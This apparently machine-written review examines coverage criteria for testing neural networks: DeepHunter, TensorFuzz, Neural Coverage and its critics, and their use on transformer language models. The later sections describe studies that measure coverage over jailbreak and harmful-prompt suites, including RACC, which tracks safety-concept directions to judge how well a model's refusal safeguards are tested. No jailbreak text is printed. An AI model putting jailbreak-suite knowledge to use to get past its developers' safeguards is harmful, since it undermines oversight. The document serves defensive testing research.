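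The original study used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the house-number collection SVHN. Yang and colleagues added the satellite-image collection EuroSAT and a larger network, ResNet-56. They measured quality in eleven ways, including how often attacks succeeded, how confident the network was in its wrong answers and how large a change an attack needed. Like Yan and colleagues, they found that none of these measures improved steadily as coverage rose.

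Steady improvement is a demanding standard, since a measure can improve overall and still dip once or twice. But the training sets grew along with coverage, so the extra data might have improved quality and made coverage look effective even if it wasn't.

Yang and colleagues then retrained some networks on failing images that raised coverage and others on failing images that did not. After each round, they measured coverage on the newly retrained network, because developers test the version they are about to release. If coverage identifies the more useful failures, the first group of networks should have been better. None of the eleven quality measures differed significantly between the groups, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a difference significant only when the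 p-value is below 0.05.) The lowest values are close enough to 0.05 that a modest benefit might have gone undetected, but there is no sign of a large one.

They also compared DeepHunter with two gradient attacks, PGD and the simpler FGSM. PGD and FGSM produced a significantly higher share of failing images (p < 0.001). The attacks use the gradient to change an image in a direction that increases the network's error, while DeepHunter mutates images at random and only then checks the result. The attacks would probably beat DeepHunter even if it didn't use coverage, so this result, though sometimes cited as evidence against coverage, is weak evidence of whether coverage helps DeepHunter.

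The strongest evidence for DeepHunter is that it exposes different failures from gradient attacks. Retraining on images from one did not repair the failures found by the other, and retraining on gradient attacks even slightly lowered accuracy on DeepHunter's failures (p = 0.024). Yan and colleagues had suspected that DeepHunter's rotations and blurring were responsible, since gradient attacks only change pixel values. But the failures remained when Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to changes in brightness, contrast, noise and individual pixels. A team that tests only with gradient attacks will therefore miss some failures. Coverage guidance may not be the reason DeepHunter finds them, though, because an unguided fuzzer with the same mutations might find them too.

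All this retraining had a cost too. Whichever tests they used, the retrained networks were significantly less accurate on ordinary images than the originals.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried something closer to practical use, with YOLOv3, a well-known object detector, looking for people in photographs of crowds. They trained it on 10,000 photographs and searched for failures in another 5,000. An altered photograph counted as a failure if the detector's score on it fell to 60% or less of its score on the original, or to 30% or less in a stricter version. In some runs, the altered photograph also had to have higher coverage than the original. They then retrained the detector on the failures and measured the relative improvement in its score:

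| Alterations used for retraining | Photographs used for testing | Coverage required | Coverage not required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, such as brightness | Adversarial | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Natural, such as brightness | Corrupted | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 63.5% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial | Corrupted | 35.9% | 36.4% |

The detector improved a great deal with or without the coverage requirement, and slightly more without it. The differences are probably noise, because each figure in the last column is an average over only two retrained detectors. In the first row, those two detectors improved by 58.3% and 68.6%, a much wider gap than the one between the columns.

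Their coverage rule also differs from a fuzzer's because it compares each altered photograph only with its own original, not with what the other photographs have covered. A thousand photographs that activate the same extra neuron would all pass, while a fuzzer would keep only the first. The experiment therefore shows that photographs with higher individual coverage aren't better training data, but it doesn't test whether a set of photographs that jointly covers more would be.

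### Distance thresholds and diversity

Most of these results don't directly concern TensorFuzz's distance rule. Dong, Harel-Canada, Yang, Pavlitskaya and their colleagues left it out, and the 2019 paper on misleading criteria is about dividing activations into regions. Only Demir and colleagues included it, and they mainly measured coverage.

The distance rule could do better, but results for similar criteria don't support this. Dong and colleagues suspect that the criteria they tested were too weak, since a few inputs are enough to fill some of them. The distance rule rarely fills up, and it considers a layer's neurons together. But surprise adequacy, the criterion in their study most like the distance rule, did no better than the rest. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, cluster-based coverage also ranked a suite full of failures last, and adversarial examples added fewer clusters than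 ordinary test images did.

Defenders of coverage often reply that it measures the variety of a test suite, so counting failures is the wrong way to judge it. The traffic-sign experiment supports their objection to counting, since its 73,316 failures came from 45 images and may represent only a few faults. A suite with ten failures from ten different causes would be more useful to a developer. Guo and colleagues list six studies that check whether coverage rises with the variety of features in a suite, six that do the same for classes, and nine that measure the variety of errors a test generator finds.

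The results on output impartiality give this defence little support for neuron coverage, since only 3 of the 64 were strongly positive and 21 were negative. Other criteria may do better, but testing them requires a measure of variety that doesn't depend on the criterion itself. Pei and colleagues used total pixel change, which is a poor measure of variety. Yuan and colleagues instead compared suites that they expected to differ in variety, but Kim and colleagues dispute the expected ranking.

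## Neural Coverage: measuring spread instead of counting regions

Yuan and colleagues built those suites to test their own criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), which they presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2023. NLC measures how much a layer's activations vary over a test suite and how strongly its neurons vary together, without using thresholds, buckets or clusters. In their benchmark, NLC ranked suites as expected far more often than any older criterion, and it guided a fuzzer to more failures. At ICSE in 2026, Kim and colleagues argued that NLC isn't a sound coverage criterion.

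### The case against thresholds

With a threshold of 0.75, activations of 0.1 and 0.7 count as the same. Yuan and colleagues object that this ignores most of a neuron's behavior. To illustrate, they trained three networks on MNIST, all with the same small design ending in a layer of two neurons. One classified digits, another generated random digits, and the third generated a digit of a requested class. They plotted the two neurons' activations for many inputs. The two generators used about the same range of activations, but the points for different digits formed separate clusters in one and overlapped in the other. A criterion that records only ranges would miss this difference.

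From examples like these, and from practical problems with the older criteria, they drew up eight requirements. A coverage criterion should:

1. use each neuron's exact activation, not just the bucket it falls into;
2. take account of neurons that rise and fall together;
3. describe how a whole layer's activations are distributed;
4. respond to how crowded or sparse different regions are, since faults seem likelier in the sparse ones;
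5. be able to start from what the training data shows;
6. work as a series of matrix operations, which graphics processors do quickly;
7. need only a small, fixed amount of work for each new input;
8. have no settings for the user to choose.

The sixth requirement matters because rewriting the older criteria as matrix operations made the calculations over 100 times faster.

The paper that introduced NLC rates it as the only one of 13 criteria that meets all eight requirements. TensorFuzz's distance rule fully meets only the fifth and sixth. But the list was drawn up to motivate NLC, so a perfect score is weak evidence that NLC works. The list also leaves out monotonicity, order independence and a known maximum, which Kim and colleagues consider essential.

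### The formula

For two neurons i and j, the covariance is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if the neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. For layers with m neurons each:

```
cov(i, j) = average of (a_i − mean of a_i) · (a_j − mean of a_j) over all inputs
layer     = (1/m²) · (sum of |cov(i, j)| over all i and j)
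NLC       = sum of the layer values
```

Here a_i is the activation of neuron i, and the vertical bars denote absolute value. If the layers differ in size, each has its own m.

Take the neurons for noses and for red again, with four pictures: a blue car at (0, 0), a portrait at (5, 0), a red car at (0, 5) and the clown at (5, 5). Each neuron has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 6.25. The covariance between them is zero, because in this suite a nose is equally common with and without red. The layer's value is therefore (6.25 + 6.25 + 0 + 0)/4, or 3.13. Without the clown, it is higher:

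| Suite | Variance of each neuron | Covariance | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue car, portrait, red car | 5.56 | −2.78 | 4.17 |
| The same three and the clown | 6.25 | 0 | 3.13 |

Adding the clown lowers NLC, even though it makes both neurons vary more. In the first three pictures, noses and red never occur together, so the covariance is negative, and the clown brings it to zero. For given variances, NLC is lowest when neurons vary independently, although that is when a suite is likely to contain the most combinations.

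The result also depends on how common the other pictures are. With eight blue cars instead of one, adding the clown would raise NLC from 1.25 to 2.58.

Yuan and colleagues argue that a covariance matrix captures the shape of a distribution because it describes how to stretch and rotate a round cloud of points to get the observed one. They criticise older criteria because they might not change if the cloud for the digit 7 rotated by 90 degrees. But if a suite contained only 7s, NLC wouldn't change either, because the rotation swaps the two variances and reverses the sign of the covariance, and the formula ignores signs.

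### Updating the value and accepting only increases

A fuzzer can update the covariance matrix without going back to earlier inputs. Suppose it has processed n inputs with mean μ and covariance matrix S, and the next k inputs have mean ν and covariance matrix T. Then:

```
new matrix = (n·S + k·T)/(n + k)  +  n·k·(μ − ν)(μ − ν)ᵀ/(n + k)²
```

For the clown, n is 3, k is 1 and T is zero. The first three pictures have a mean nose activation of 1.67, which is 3.33 below the clown's. The new variance is 3 × 5.56/4 + 3 × 3.33²/16, or 6.25, as before.

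The work per input doesn't grow during a run, whereas TensorFuzz has more stored vectors to search as the run continues. Yuan and colleagues needed 4.4 seconds to compute NLC for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on the ResNet, compared with 75.9 seconds for the distance rule. They describe the work per update as proportional to the number of neurons, but the matrix has m² entries.

Because a new input can lower NLC, they added a rule: if the value would fall, keep the old one and discard the input. For a single neuron, the formula above implies that a new activation raises the variance only if its distance from the mean exceeds

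```
(standard deviation) · √((n + 1)/n)
```

After many inputs, this is almost exactly one standard deviation. If a neuron's activations follow a bell curve, about 68% of ordinary inputs produce activations within that distance of the mean.

Extreme inputs, however, have a large effect. If 10,000 inputs give a neuron's output a variance of 1, adding a single input whose output is 1,000 away from the mean raises the variance to about 101. NLC has no check for whether such an input is realistic, so a picture of static could in principle add more to the coverage score than thousands of photographs.

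### Ranking suites by variety

The benchmark covered nine networks: the three image classifiers on each of two datasets, the LSTM for film reviews, and two versions of the image generator BigGAN. For the classifiers and the LSTM, Yuan and colleagues expected the real test data to score highest, the larger set of altered copies to come second, and the smaller set to come last. NLC produced this order every time. These are the increases over the value for the training data:

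| Network and data | Real inputs | Larger set of copies | Smaller set of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, reviews | 1,279.81 | 132.99 | 11.01 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 403.95 | 0.004 | 0 |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 6,006.38 | 113.37 | 11.00 |
| VGG, ImageNet | 20,327.50 | 413.50 | 49.50 |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 10,693.50 | 757.25 | 86.25 |

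The published figures for the older criteria cover 164 combinations of criterion, setting, network and dataset. The expected order appears in only five of them, four with the distance rule on ImageNet and one with distance-based surprise on the reviews.

Much of this advantage follows from the formula. Variance is an average, so ten times as many similar inputs don't necessarily raise it, whereas a count of neurons or clusters can only stay the same or grow as inputs are added. The larger set of copies probably still scored above the smaller one because the method accepts only increases. Both sets should have about the same spread, but more copies give more chances of an increase.

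The results for BigGAN are perhaps more convincing. On the CIFAR-10 version, 3,200 inputs from all ten classes gave an NLC of 654, while 16,000 from only five classes gave 281. On the ImageNet version, 3,200 inputs from all classes also scored higher than 16,000 from half of them, by 3,141 to 2,637. None of the older criteria ranked all five suites in the expected order under any setting.

NLC values aren't comparable between networks. The same CIFAR-10 photographs raised NLC by 404 on VGG and by 1 on the ResNet, though nothing suggests that VGG was tested 400 times as thoroughly.

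### Adversarial examples

Yuan and colleagues also expected suites of adversarial examples to score higher than the ordinary test images, because nearly all such examples expose failures. On the ResNet, the test images raised NLC by 1.0, Carlini–Wagner examples by 2.4 and PGD examples by 22.9. The order was the same on the other two CIFAR-10 classifiers.

Neuron boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage also passed this test, so the researchers added a control using 1,000 test images with adversarial noise that didn't change the network's answer. They reasoned that a criterion that responds to failures should rank these images below the 10,000 ordinary ones. NLC did so on all three networks and for both attacks, with values of 0.13 to 0.20 on the ResNet. The two older criteria ranked the harmless Carlini–Wagner images above the ordinary ones, apparently because the noise alone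 pushed neurons outside their training ranges.

This control is a good idea, but it could separate failures from noise more cleanly. The main test used almost fifty times as many failing images as the control used harmless ones. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of failing and harmless images, altered by about the same amount.

### Fuzzing with Neural Coverage

For the fuzzing experiment, Yuan and colleagues gave each fuzzer 1,000 test images as seeds and let it run for 10,000 rounds or six hours. In each round, the fuzzer tried up to 50 mutations of one image and kept the first mutant that stayed within the limits on pixel changes and raised coverage. The mutations changed brightness or contrast, moved, scaled or rotated the image, blurred it, or gave it the texture of a painting. The unguided baseline skipped both checks. Some of the results on the ResNets were:

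| Guidance | Failures / mutants kept, CIFAR-10 | Failures / mutants kept, ImageNet | Wrong classes, ImageNet | FID, CIFAR-10 | FID, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 | 595 | 185.6 | 131.9 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 | 672 | 176.6 | 99.4 |
| Top-k patterns | 5,983 / 9,380 | 7,190 / 10,000 | 711 | 170.2 | 101.1 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 | 732 | 167.9 | 98.9 |

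"Wrong classes" counts the different classes among the network's wrong answers. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of a set of images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. NLC led on all these measures, though its lead in FID over the other guided fuzzers was small. On CIFAR-10, it also spread the wrong answers most evenly over the ten classes.

On ImageNet, NLC led to 39% more failures than top-k patterns, which are again the most useful comparison because they come close to unguided fuzzing. This is better evidence than the TensorFuzz experiments that a criterion can help a fuzzer, because the mutations, seeds and pixel limits were the same.

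However, the 99.75% failure rate may be inflated by images that no longer show the original object. The fuzzer could change up to a fifth of the pixels by any amount, or every pixel by up to 102 on a scale of 0 to 255. The published algorithm also compares each mutant with its immediate parent, so changes could accumulate beyond these limits. FID can't rule this out because it measures a collection of images as a whole. People would have to label a sample of the images to find out.

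### Adding a test can lower the score

Kim and colleagues begin their review with a single-neuron example in which variance violates monotonicity, the requirement that adding tests never lowers coverage. Two tests with activations of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding tests with activations of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the new tests may cover interesting boundary cases.

Yuan and colleagues knew that variance could fall as tests are added, so they accept only tests that increase it. This makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the program rejects +5 and −5, and the variance stays at 100. If +5 and −5 come first, it accepts all four tests, and the variance ends at 62.5.

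To see how much input order matters on real networks, Kim and colleagues computed NLC for the same test images in 20 random orders. On CIFAR-10, the lowest value was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. These gaps are too small to explain the benchmark's main results, where real inputs scored at least twice as high as the larger set of copies, but they could matter to a tester checking whether a suite has improved by 5%.

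NLC also has no upper bound, so a tester can't convert it into a percentage or know when to stop. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they weren't trying to establish a maximum, and they advise developers to raise the value as far as they can. They regard a value that stops rising as a sign that testing has explored nearly all of the network's behaviour. The clown example gives reason to doubt this, because NLC can fall when a suite gains a new combination.

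### What the sum leaves out

Adding up the entries of a covariance matrix also loses information about which neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues give two matrices for a layer of three neurons:

```
4 1 0        4 0 2
1 4 1        0 4 0
0 1 4        2 0 4
```

In the left matrix, the second neuron varies with each of the other two. In the right matrix, the first and third vary together and the second is independent. Both matrices have the same NLC because the entries of each add up to 16. The sum also counts each covariance between two neurons twice, but each variance once.

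They suggest using the determinant instead, a single number that reflects the volume of the cloud of activations. It is 56 for the left matrix and 48 for the right one. It would also handle the clown better, since adding that picture raises the determinant from 23.1 to 39.1. They acknowledge that it takes more computation and would still lack monotonicity and an upper bound.

The determinant has a more basic problem. It is zero if any neuron in the layer never varies, whatever the other neurons do, or if the suite has no more inputs than the layer has neurons. A tester would first have to drop constant neurons or adjust the matrix, which would bring back some of the settings that NLC was meant to avoid.

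Another problem is that one layer can dominate when the layers are added together. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total for every network and dataset they tried. This is probably due to the scale of the activations. Covariance multiplies two activations, so a layer whose activations are ten times larger contributes a hundred times as much. A tester who uses NLC therefore doesn't have to choose a layer, but in effect measures mostly the last one, which produces the logits in these classifiers.

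This might also explain why, in the results on adversarial examples, NLC was highest for PGD and lowest for harmless noise. PGD keeps pushing the network towards a wrong answer and can produce very large logits, while the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to the input that produces a wrong answer. Harmless noise needn't move the logits far. We would expect these results if NLC mainly measured how far apart the logits were, but neither paper tests this explanation.

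### The dispute over the expected rankings

Kim and colleagues also reject the benchmark's assumption that a suite that is more diverse or triggers more failures must have higher coverage. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug usually covers less code than a large suite of routine tests that triggers none. A suite of only rare cases could be very diverse and still leave most normal behaviour untested.

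This objection is strong against the adversarial part of the benchmark but weaker against the comparison with noisy copies, because 10,000 different photographs would seem to test more of both normal and unusual behaviour than copies of 100. To challenge that ranking, they compared histograms of neuron activations using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Copies of 100 randomly chosen images had a divergence of 0.00006 from the full CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 0.0114 for copies of 100 images from a single cluster. They concluded that copies of a small sample can keep most of the original diversity.

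But the measure seems better suited to showing that a sample is representative. An average over 100 random images will usually be close to the average over 10,000, and repeating each image a hundred times doesn't change it, so by this measure the duplicates would be as diverse as the 100 originals. A second check has a similar limitation. They grouped the test images into 40 clusters and found that 40 images, one from each, were enough to reach all of them. The number of clusters limits how much variety this check can detect.

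They also tested whether harmless adversarial noise weakens a test suite, using 101 "mutants", copies of a CIFAR-10 network with deliberately introduced developer mistakes. The ordinary test images exposed 44 and the noisy images exposed 46. This is a reasonable argument against dismissing noisy images, since noise can push an image closer to the boundary between classes. However, a difference of two mutants is small, and they seem to have added noise to the whole test set, while the original benchmark compared 1,000 noisy images with 10,000 ordinary ones.

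### Using it to guide a fuzzer

Several of the review's proposals would be easy to adopt. Testers could report a separate value for each layer, much as code coverage tools do for each file. Researchers could compare criteria by how well they reflect a test suite's ability to expose real or deliberately introduced faults. Kim and colleagues also suggest building a series of suites, each containing the previous one, and measuring how much coverage rises at each step. This avoids an arbitrary ranking but brings back the problem of suite size, because every step adds tests.

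Kim and colleagues' review leaves the fuzzing results largely unchallenged. They call this part of the study properly designed and accept that raising NLC could be a useful goal for a test generator. Nobody seems to have repeated the fuzzing experiment on the same networks, and Yuan and colleagues had apparently not published a reply to the review by December 2026. In language models, Ren and colleagues found that adding adversarial texts lowered the plain version of NLC.

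Rejecting the clown picture may be a bigger problem for fuzzing than the formal objections are. A fuzzer that follows the rule discards the picture and can't mutate it further, whereas a person judging a finished suite can keep it even though the score fell.

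## Transformer language models

Most experiments with coverage criteria have used image classifiers, whose inputs all have the same size. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text of any length into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention module, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A neuron therefore outputs one activation per token, and a tester has to combine these activations into one number before applying the earlier criteria.

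Suppose a neuron gives the following activations on a short text and on the same text with eight extra tokens in front. (In a real transformer, the extra tokens would also affect the last four activations.)

| Text | Activations | Average | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0, 0, 3, 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Long | eight zeros, then 0, 0, 3, 1 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

If the tester averages the activations over all tokens and sets the threshold at 0.75, only the short text covers the neuron. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but long texts tend to have higher maxima and so cover more neurons. In models that process text from left to right, such as Llama, only the last token's activations can depend on the whole text. Its activation vector is the nearest equivalent of the hidden state that TensorFuzz recorded for its Shakespeare model.

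The layers are also much wider than LeNet's. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, each of the 32 feed-forward networks has a middle layer of 11,008 neurons. NLC's covariance matrices for these layers alone would take about 15.5 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal states for 8,000 prompts.

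Text is also harder to mutate than images. A fuzzer can brighten a pixel by 1%, but the smallest edit to a text changes a whole character, which may alter how the text is split into tokens and move the activation vector a long way. Deleting the word "not" can reverse the correct answer. Ren and colleagues ruled out swapping words because it can change the meaning, as when "I saw a man with a telescope" becomes "I saw a telescope with a man". Their fuzzer replaces words with synonyms, changes tenses and repeats words.

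### Which criteria fit a transformer

Ren and colleagues count the outputs of the attention modules and of both layers in each feed-forward network as neurons. They leave out the queries, keys and values, which are intermediate numbers that determine how much each token draws on the others. They average each neuron's activations over all tokens, much as testers of image networks average over positions in an image.

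They kept neuron coverage, three of DeepGauge's criteria (k-multisection, neuron boundary and strong neuron activation) and two versions of NLC, one of which accepts only increases. They also included causality-aware coverage, which uses statistical tests to infer connections between neurons and reports the share of the network's real connections that it recovers. They dropped several others, mainly for cost:

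- Sign-sign coverage compares every pair of tests, which means about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 texts.
- Criteria that count combinations of neurons or paths through several layers have exponentially many items to cover.
- Top-k criteria sort every layer's activations for each test.
- DeepImportance traces each answer back through the network, which they consider often impractical.

They also exclude surprise adequacy because it compares inputs with the training data and doesn't count parts of the network. Their review doesn't mention TensorFuzz's distance rule.

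Zhou and colleagues made almost the opposite selection. They kept the top-k criteria and dropped the three DeepGauge criteria that Ren and colleagues used, because those three require each neuron's range over the training data. Measuring these ranges is impractical for a general language model trained on an enormous collection of text. It is feasible for models fine-tuned on one task, like those in the 2026 study, where the classification datasets had 25,000 to 550,000 training texts.

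The main results in that study cover BERT (110 million parameters), T5 (220 million) and Llama 2 (7 billion). The four classification tasks were to identify a news story's topic, judge whether a film review is positive, decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and decide whether one sentence follows from another. The two generation tasks were translation and summarisation.

### Errors add little beyond novelty

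Ren and colleagues first asked whether coverage responds to errors or merely to new inputs. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets of the same size. In one set, edits such as "Htow" for "How" left the model's answer unchanged, while in the other, similar edits made the answer wrong. The tests of NLC on adversarial images lacked this equal-sized comparison.

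Both sets raised coverage by nearly the same amount. These are some of the increases in percentage points, with harmless edits first and errors second:

| Criterion | Decoder models, such as Llama 2 | Encoder models, such as BERT | Encoder-decoder models, such as T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| Neuron boundary | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
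| Causality-aware | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

Ren and colleagues give the average extra coverage from errors, compared with harmless edits, as 0.32% in their main finding and 0.28% in the accompanying text. The values in their table give a difference of about 0.23 percentage points, as harmless edits raised coverage by 4.6 points on average and errors by 4.8. All three figures support the same conclusion.

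The difference is statistically significant for several criteria, including causality-aware coverage on all three types of model, so errors do seem to add some coverage. But the attacks edit a text until the model's answer changes, so the erroneous texts may contain more edits than the harmless ones. If they do, the small remaining difference might have little to do with errors.

### Variety and balance

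Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 real texts with an equally large set of slightly altered copies of a few texts, and with a larger set of such copies. They expected the real texts to score highest and the smaller set of copies lowest. This order appeared in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion setting for classification, and in 18 of 22 for generation. (In one of the 26, the published values don't actually follow the order.)

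Most of the failures concern the order of the two sets of copies, and it isn't obvious which set should score higher. The comparison between the real texts and the equally large set of copies is clearer. In the published values, the real texts scored higher in 52 of 55 cases, and the other three were ties in which neuron coverage was at least 99%.

The older criteria did much worse in the similar test on images, where they usually failed to rank real photographs above a larger set of noisy copies. Averaging over tokens may explain part of the difference. Changing one word in a text of 40 tokens directly affects only a small part of the average, whereas noise in an image affects every pixel.

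The next experiment tested the effect of class balance by comparing coverage from 2,500 texts of one class, 5,000 of the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. On Llama 2, doubling the number of texts from one class raised neuron boundary coverage from 31.3% to 32.7%, while splitting the 5,000 texts between two classes raised it to 45.0%. A tester could use coverage to notice that a test suite lacks a whole class, although counting labels would be easier if the texts have them.

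### A small gain in fuzzing

For the fuzzing experiment, Ren and colleagues started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 mutants with each method. A mutant counted as adversarial if it changed the model's answer:

| Guidance | Adversarial mutants out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
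| Any of the three | 2,045 |

The combined method raised the share of adversarial mutants from 15.89% to 20.45%, a relative increase of 29%. The paper's abstract reports this gain as 4.56 percentage points, but the introduction gives 3.35%, which matches none of the results. Neuron coverage alone produced only 15 more adversarial mutants than no guidance, a difference well within what chance could produce.

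The unguided runs seem to have mutated only the original texts, so some or all of the gain could come from letting edits build up, as in the TensorFuzz experiments. Neuron coverage is often nearly full at the start, so a fuzzer guided by it keeps few mutants and behaves much like an unguided one.

Ren and colleagues say the combination produced a larger gain because the criteria capture different aspects of the model's behaviour. But any mutant that raises strong neuron activation coverage also raises neuron boundary coverage, so using both doesn't make the fuzzer keep any more mutants than boundary coverage alone. The combination therefore adds only neuron coverage, which hardly helped on its own. This makes the jump from 1,815 to 2,045 hard to explain by differences between the criteria, and repeated runs would show how much of it is due to chance.

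On the generation tasks, guided testing worsened the models' output more than unguided testing did, as intended. BLEU, a score for how closely an output matches a reference text, fell by 7.1% without guidance and by 10.7% with guidance from the combined coverage. Computing the combined coverage took over two hours, compared with about four and a half minutes for classification.

The criteria performed about equally well on BERT, T5 and Llama 2, so Ren and colleagues conclude that model size made little difference between 110 million and 7 billion parameters. These models are old and small by the standards of 2026, and the texts had at most 256 tokens. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, one strange word would barely change an average over all tokens.

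### The distance rule on language models

Zhou and colleagues tested TensorFuzz's criterion on four models with up to 27 billion parameters, using the activations at the last token of each prompt. Letting the models generate further tokens generally made it harder to tell different kinds of prompt apart, especially in the larger models.

They began with 1,500 ordinary questions and added either 500 paraphrases of them or 500 jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. If every prompt counted as new, either addition would raise the count by 33%. These are the results for the attention modules:

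| Model | Distance threshold L | Share of original vectors stored | Rise from paraphrases | Rise from jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 5 | 1% | 28% | 84% |
| Pythia-12B | 500 | 12% | 13% | 42% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50 | 21% | 25% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1,000 | 94% | 31% | 32% |

The third column is the published count divided by the product of the number of questions and the number of blocks, which assumes that the count sums the clusters across all blocks. On Gemma, nearly every vector was new even at L = 1,000, so the criterion did little more than count prompts. On OPT and Pythia, where the threshold was coarser relative to the activations, jailbreak prompts raised the count about three times as much as paraphrases did.

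The choice of layer also mattered. In Llama 2's feed-forward networks, paraphrases raised the count by 18% and jailbreak prompts raised it by 67%, but the two increases were almost equal in its attention modules. Neuron coverage needed a different threshold for each model, from 0.1 for OPT to 50 for Gemma.

The count may mostly reflect a prompt's wording, so the larger rises do not show that it detects faults. Jailbreak prompts often have unusual wording, and the ones tested came from a different dataset than the ordinary questions. On OPT, harmful requests without the jailbreak wording raised the count by only 13%, less than the paraphrases did.

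### RACC: coverage of safety concepts

One response is to stop treating all neurons alike. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage only along directions in a model's hidden states that represent safety concepts, in order to judge whether a set of harmful prompts tests the model's safeguards thoroughly. A hidden state is the vector that passes from one block to the next.

To find the directions, they take a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over a benchmark's categories. The procedure has four steps:

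1. Run the calibration prompts through the model and record their hidden states in a middle layer.
2. Subtract the average hidden state, μ.
3. Apply principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most, and keep the first 64.
4. For a new prompt x, measure how far its hidden state h(x) extends along each direction v_j:

```
concept activation f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)
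```

Suppose a model has only two numbers per hidden state, the average is μ = (2, 1), and one direction is (0.6, 0.8). A prompt at (7, 6) has a concept activation of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. A prompt at (−6, 7) has an activation of 0, although it is 10 away from the average. TensorFuzz with L = 5 would treat the second prompt as new if its store held only the average. RACC would ignore that prompt if this were the only direction.

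Some directions have a recognisable meaning. In Vicuna, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, the example prompts for one direction are about weapons and those for another are about self-harm. Wei and colleagues describe only five of the first ten directions, so the others may be less clear.

They then define six criteria. The first three treat each concept separately, and the last three concern combinations:

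| Criterion | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | share of concepts that some prompt activates above 5.0 |
| Top-k feature coverage | share of concepts that are among the two strongest for some prompt |
| Feature intensity coverage | share of intervals reached, with ten for each concept |
| Semantic cluster coverage | share of 32 clusters of calibration prompts that are nearest to some prompt |
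| Pairwise concept coverage | share of concept pairs that some prompt activates together, both above 2.5 |
| Cluster boundary coverage | share of the 32 clusters with a prompt that is nearest to them but more than 8.0 away |

Each criterion counts how many items are covered from a list that the calibration set fixes in advance. The count is therefore monotonic, doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, and has a known maximum, whereas TensorFuzz's count has none of these properties. The 64 concepts form 2,016 pairs, so pairwise coverage can still reward unusual combinations, like the clown's red nose.

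### Redundant and harmless prompts

Wei and colleagues tested RACC on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters. They started with a suite of harmful prompts from one of two benchmarks and added different kinds of prompt. For comparison, they averaged five neuron criteria: neuron coverage, two top-k criteria, NLC and cluster-based coverage. The average rises in coverage were:

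| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, OR-Bench | Neurons, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Paraphrases | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless instructions | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreak prompts | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

Adding harmless instructions raised the neuron criteria most and RACC least. Like the neuron criteria, cluster-based coverage rose more with harmless instructions (30% and 39% on the two benchmarks) than with additional harmful prompts (12% on both). Replacing some of the original prompts with harmless instructions raised the neuron criteria by 17% and 30% but lowered RACC by 5% and 10%.

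A request for a recipe probably activates a model differently from a request for a weapon, so the neuron criteria correctly register a difference. The recipe request would be a useful addition to a general test suite, but it doesn't help test whether the model refuses harmful requests.

The choice of coverage criterion matters when testers have too many prompts to run. In one experiment, half of the candidate prompts were invalid because they were paraphrases or harmless instructions. When each criterion selected half of the batches from SorryBench, 70% of RACC's selections were valid, compared with 25% for the neuron criteria. Random selection would give about 50%, so the neuron criteria did worse than chance.

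RACC also increased with the variety of prompts when their number stayed the same. With 100 prompts, going from two categories of harm to ten raised its average by 52%, while the neuron average rose by 1%.

### What the chosen concepts leave out

RACC's scores depend on the calibration prompts. Wei and colleagues calibrated it on two categories of harm, then compared 100-prompt suites that each covered two categories. A suite from two other categories scored 25% lower than one from the calibration categories. They take this to suggest that RACC measures the intended concepts, which is reasonable if the tester's list of harms is complete. If it isn't, a suite could cover an unlisted harm thoroughly and still score low.

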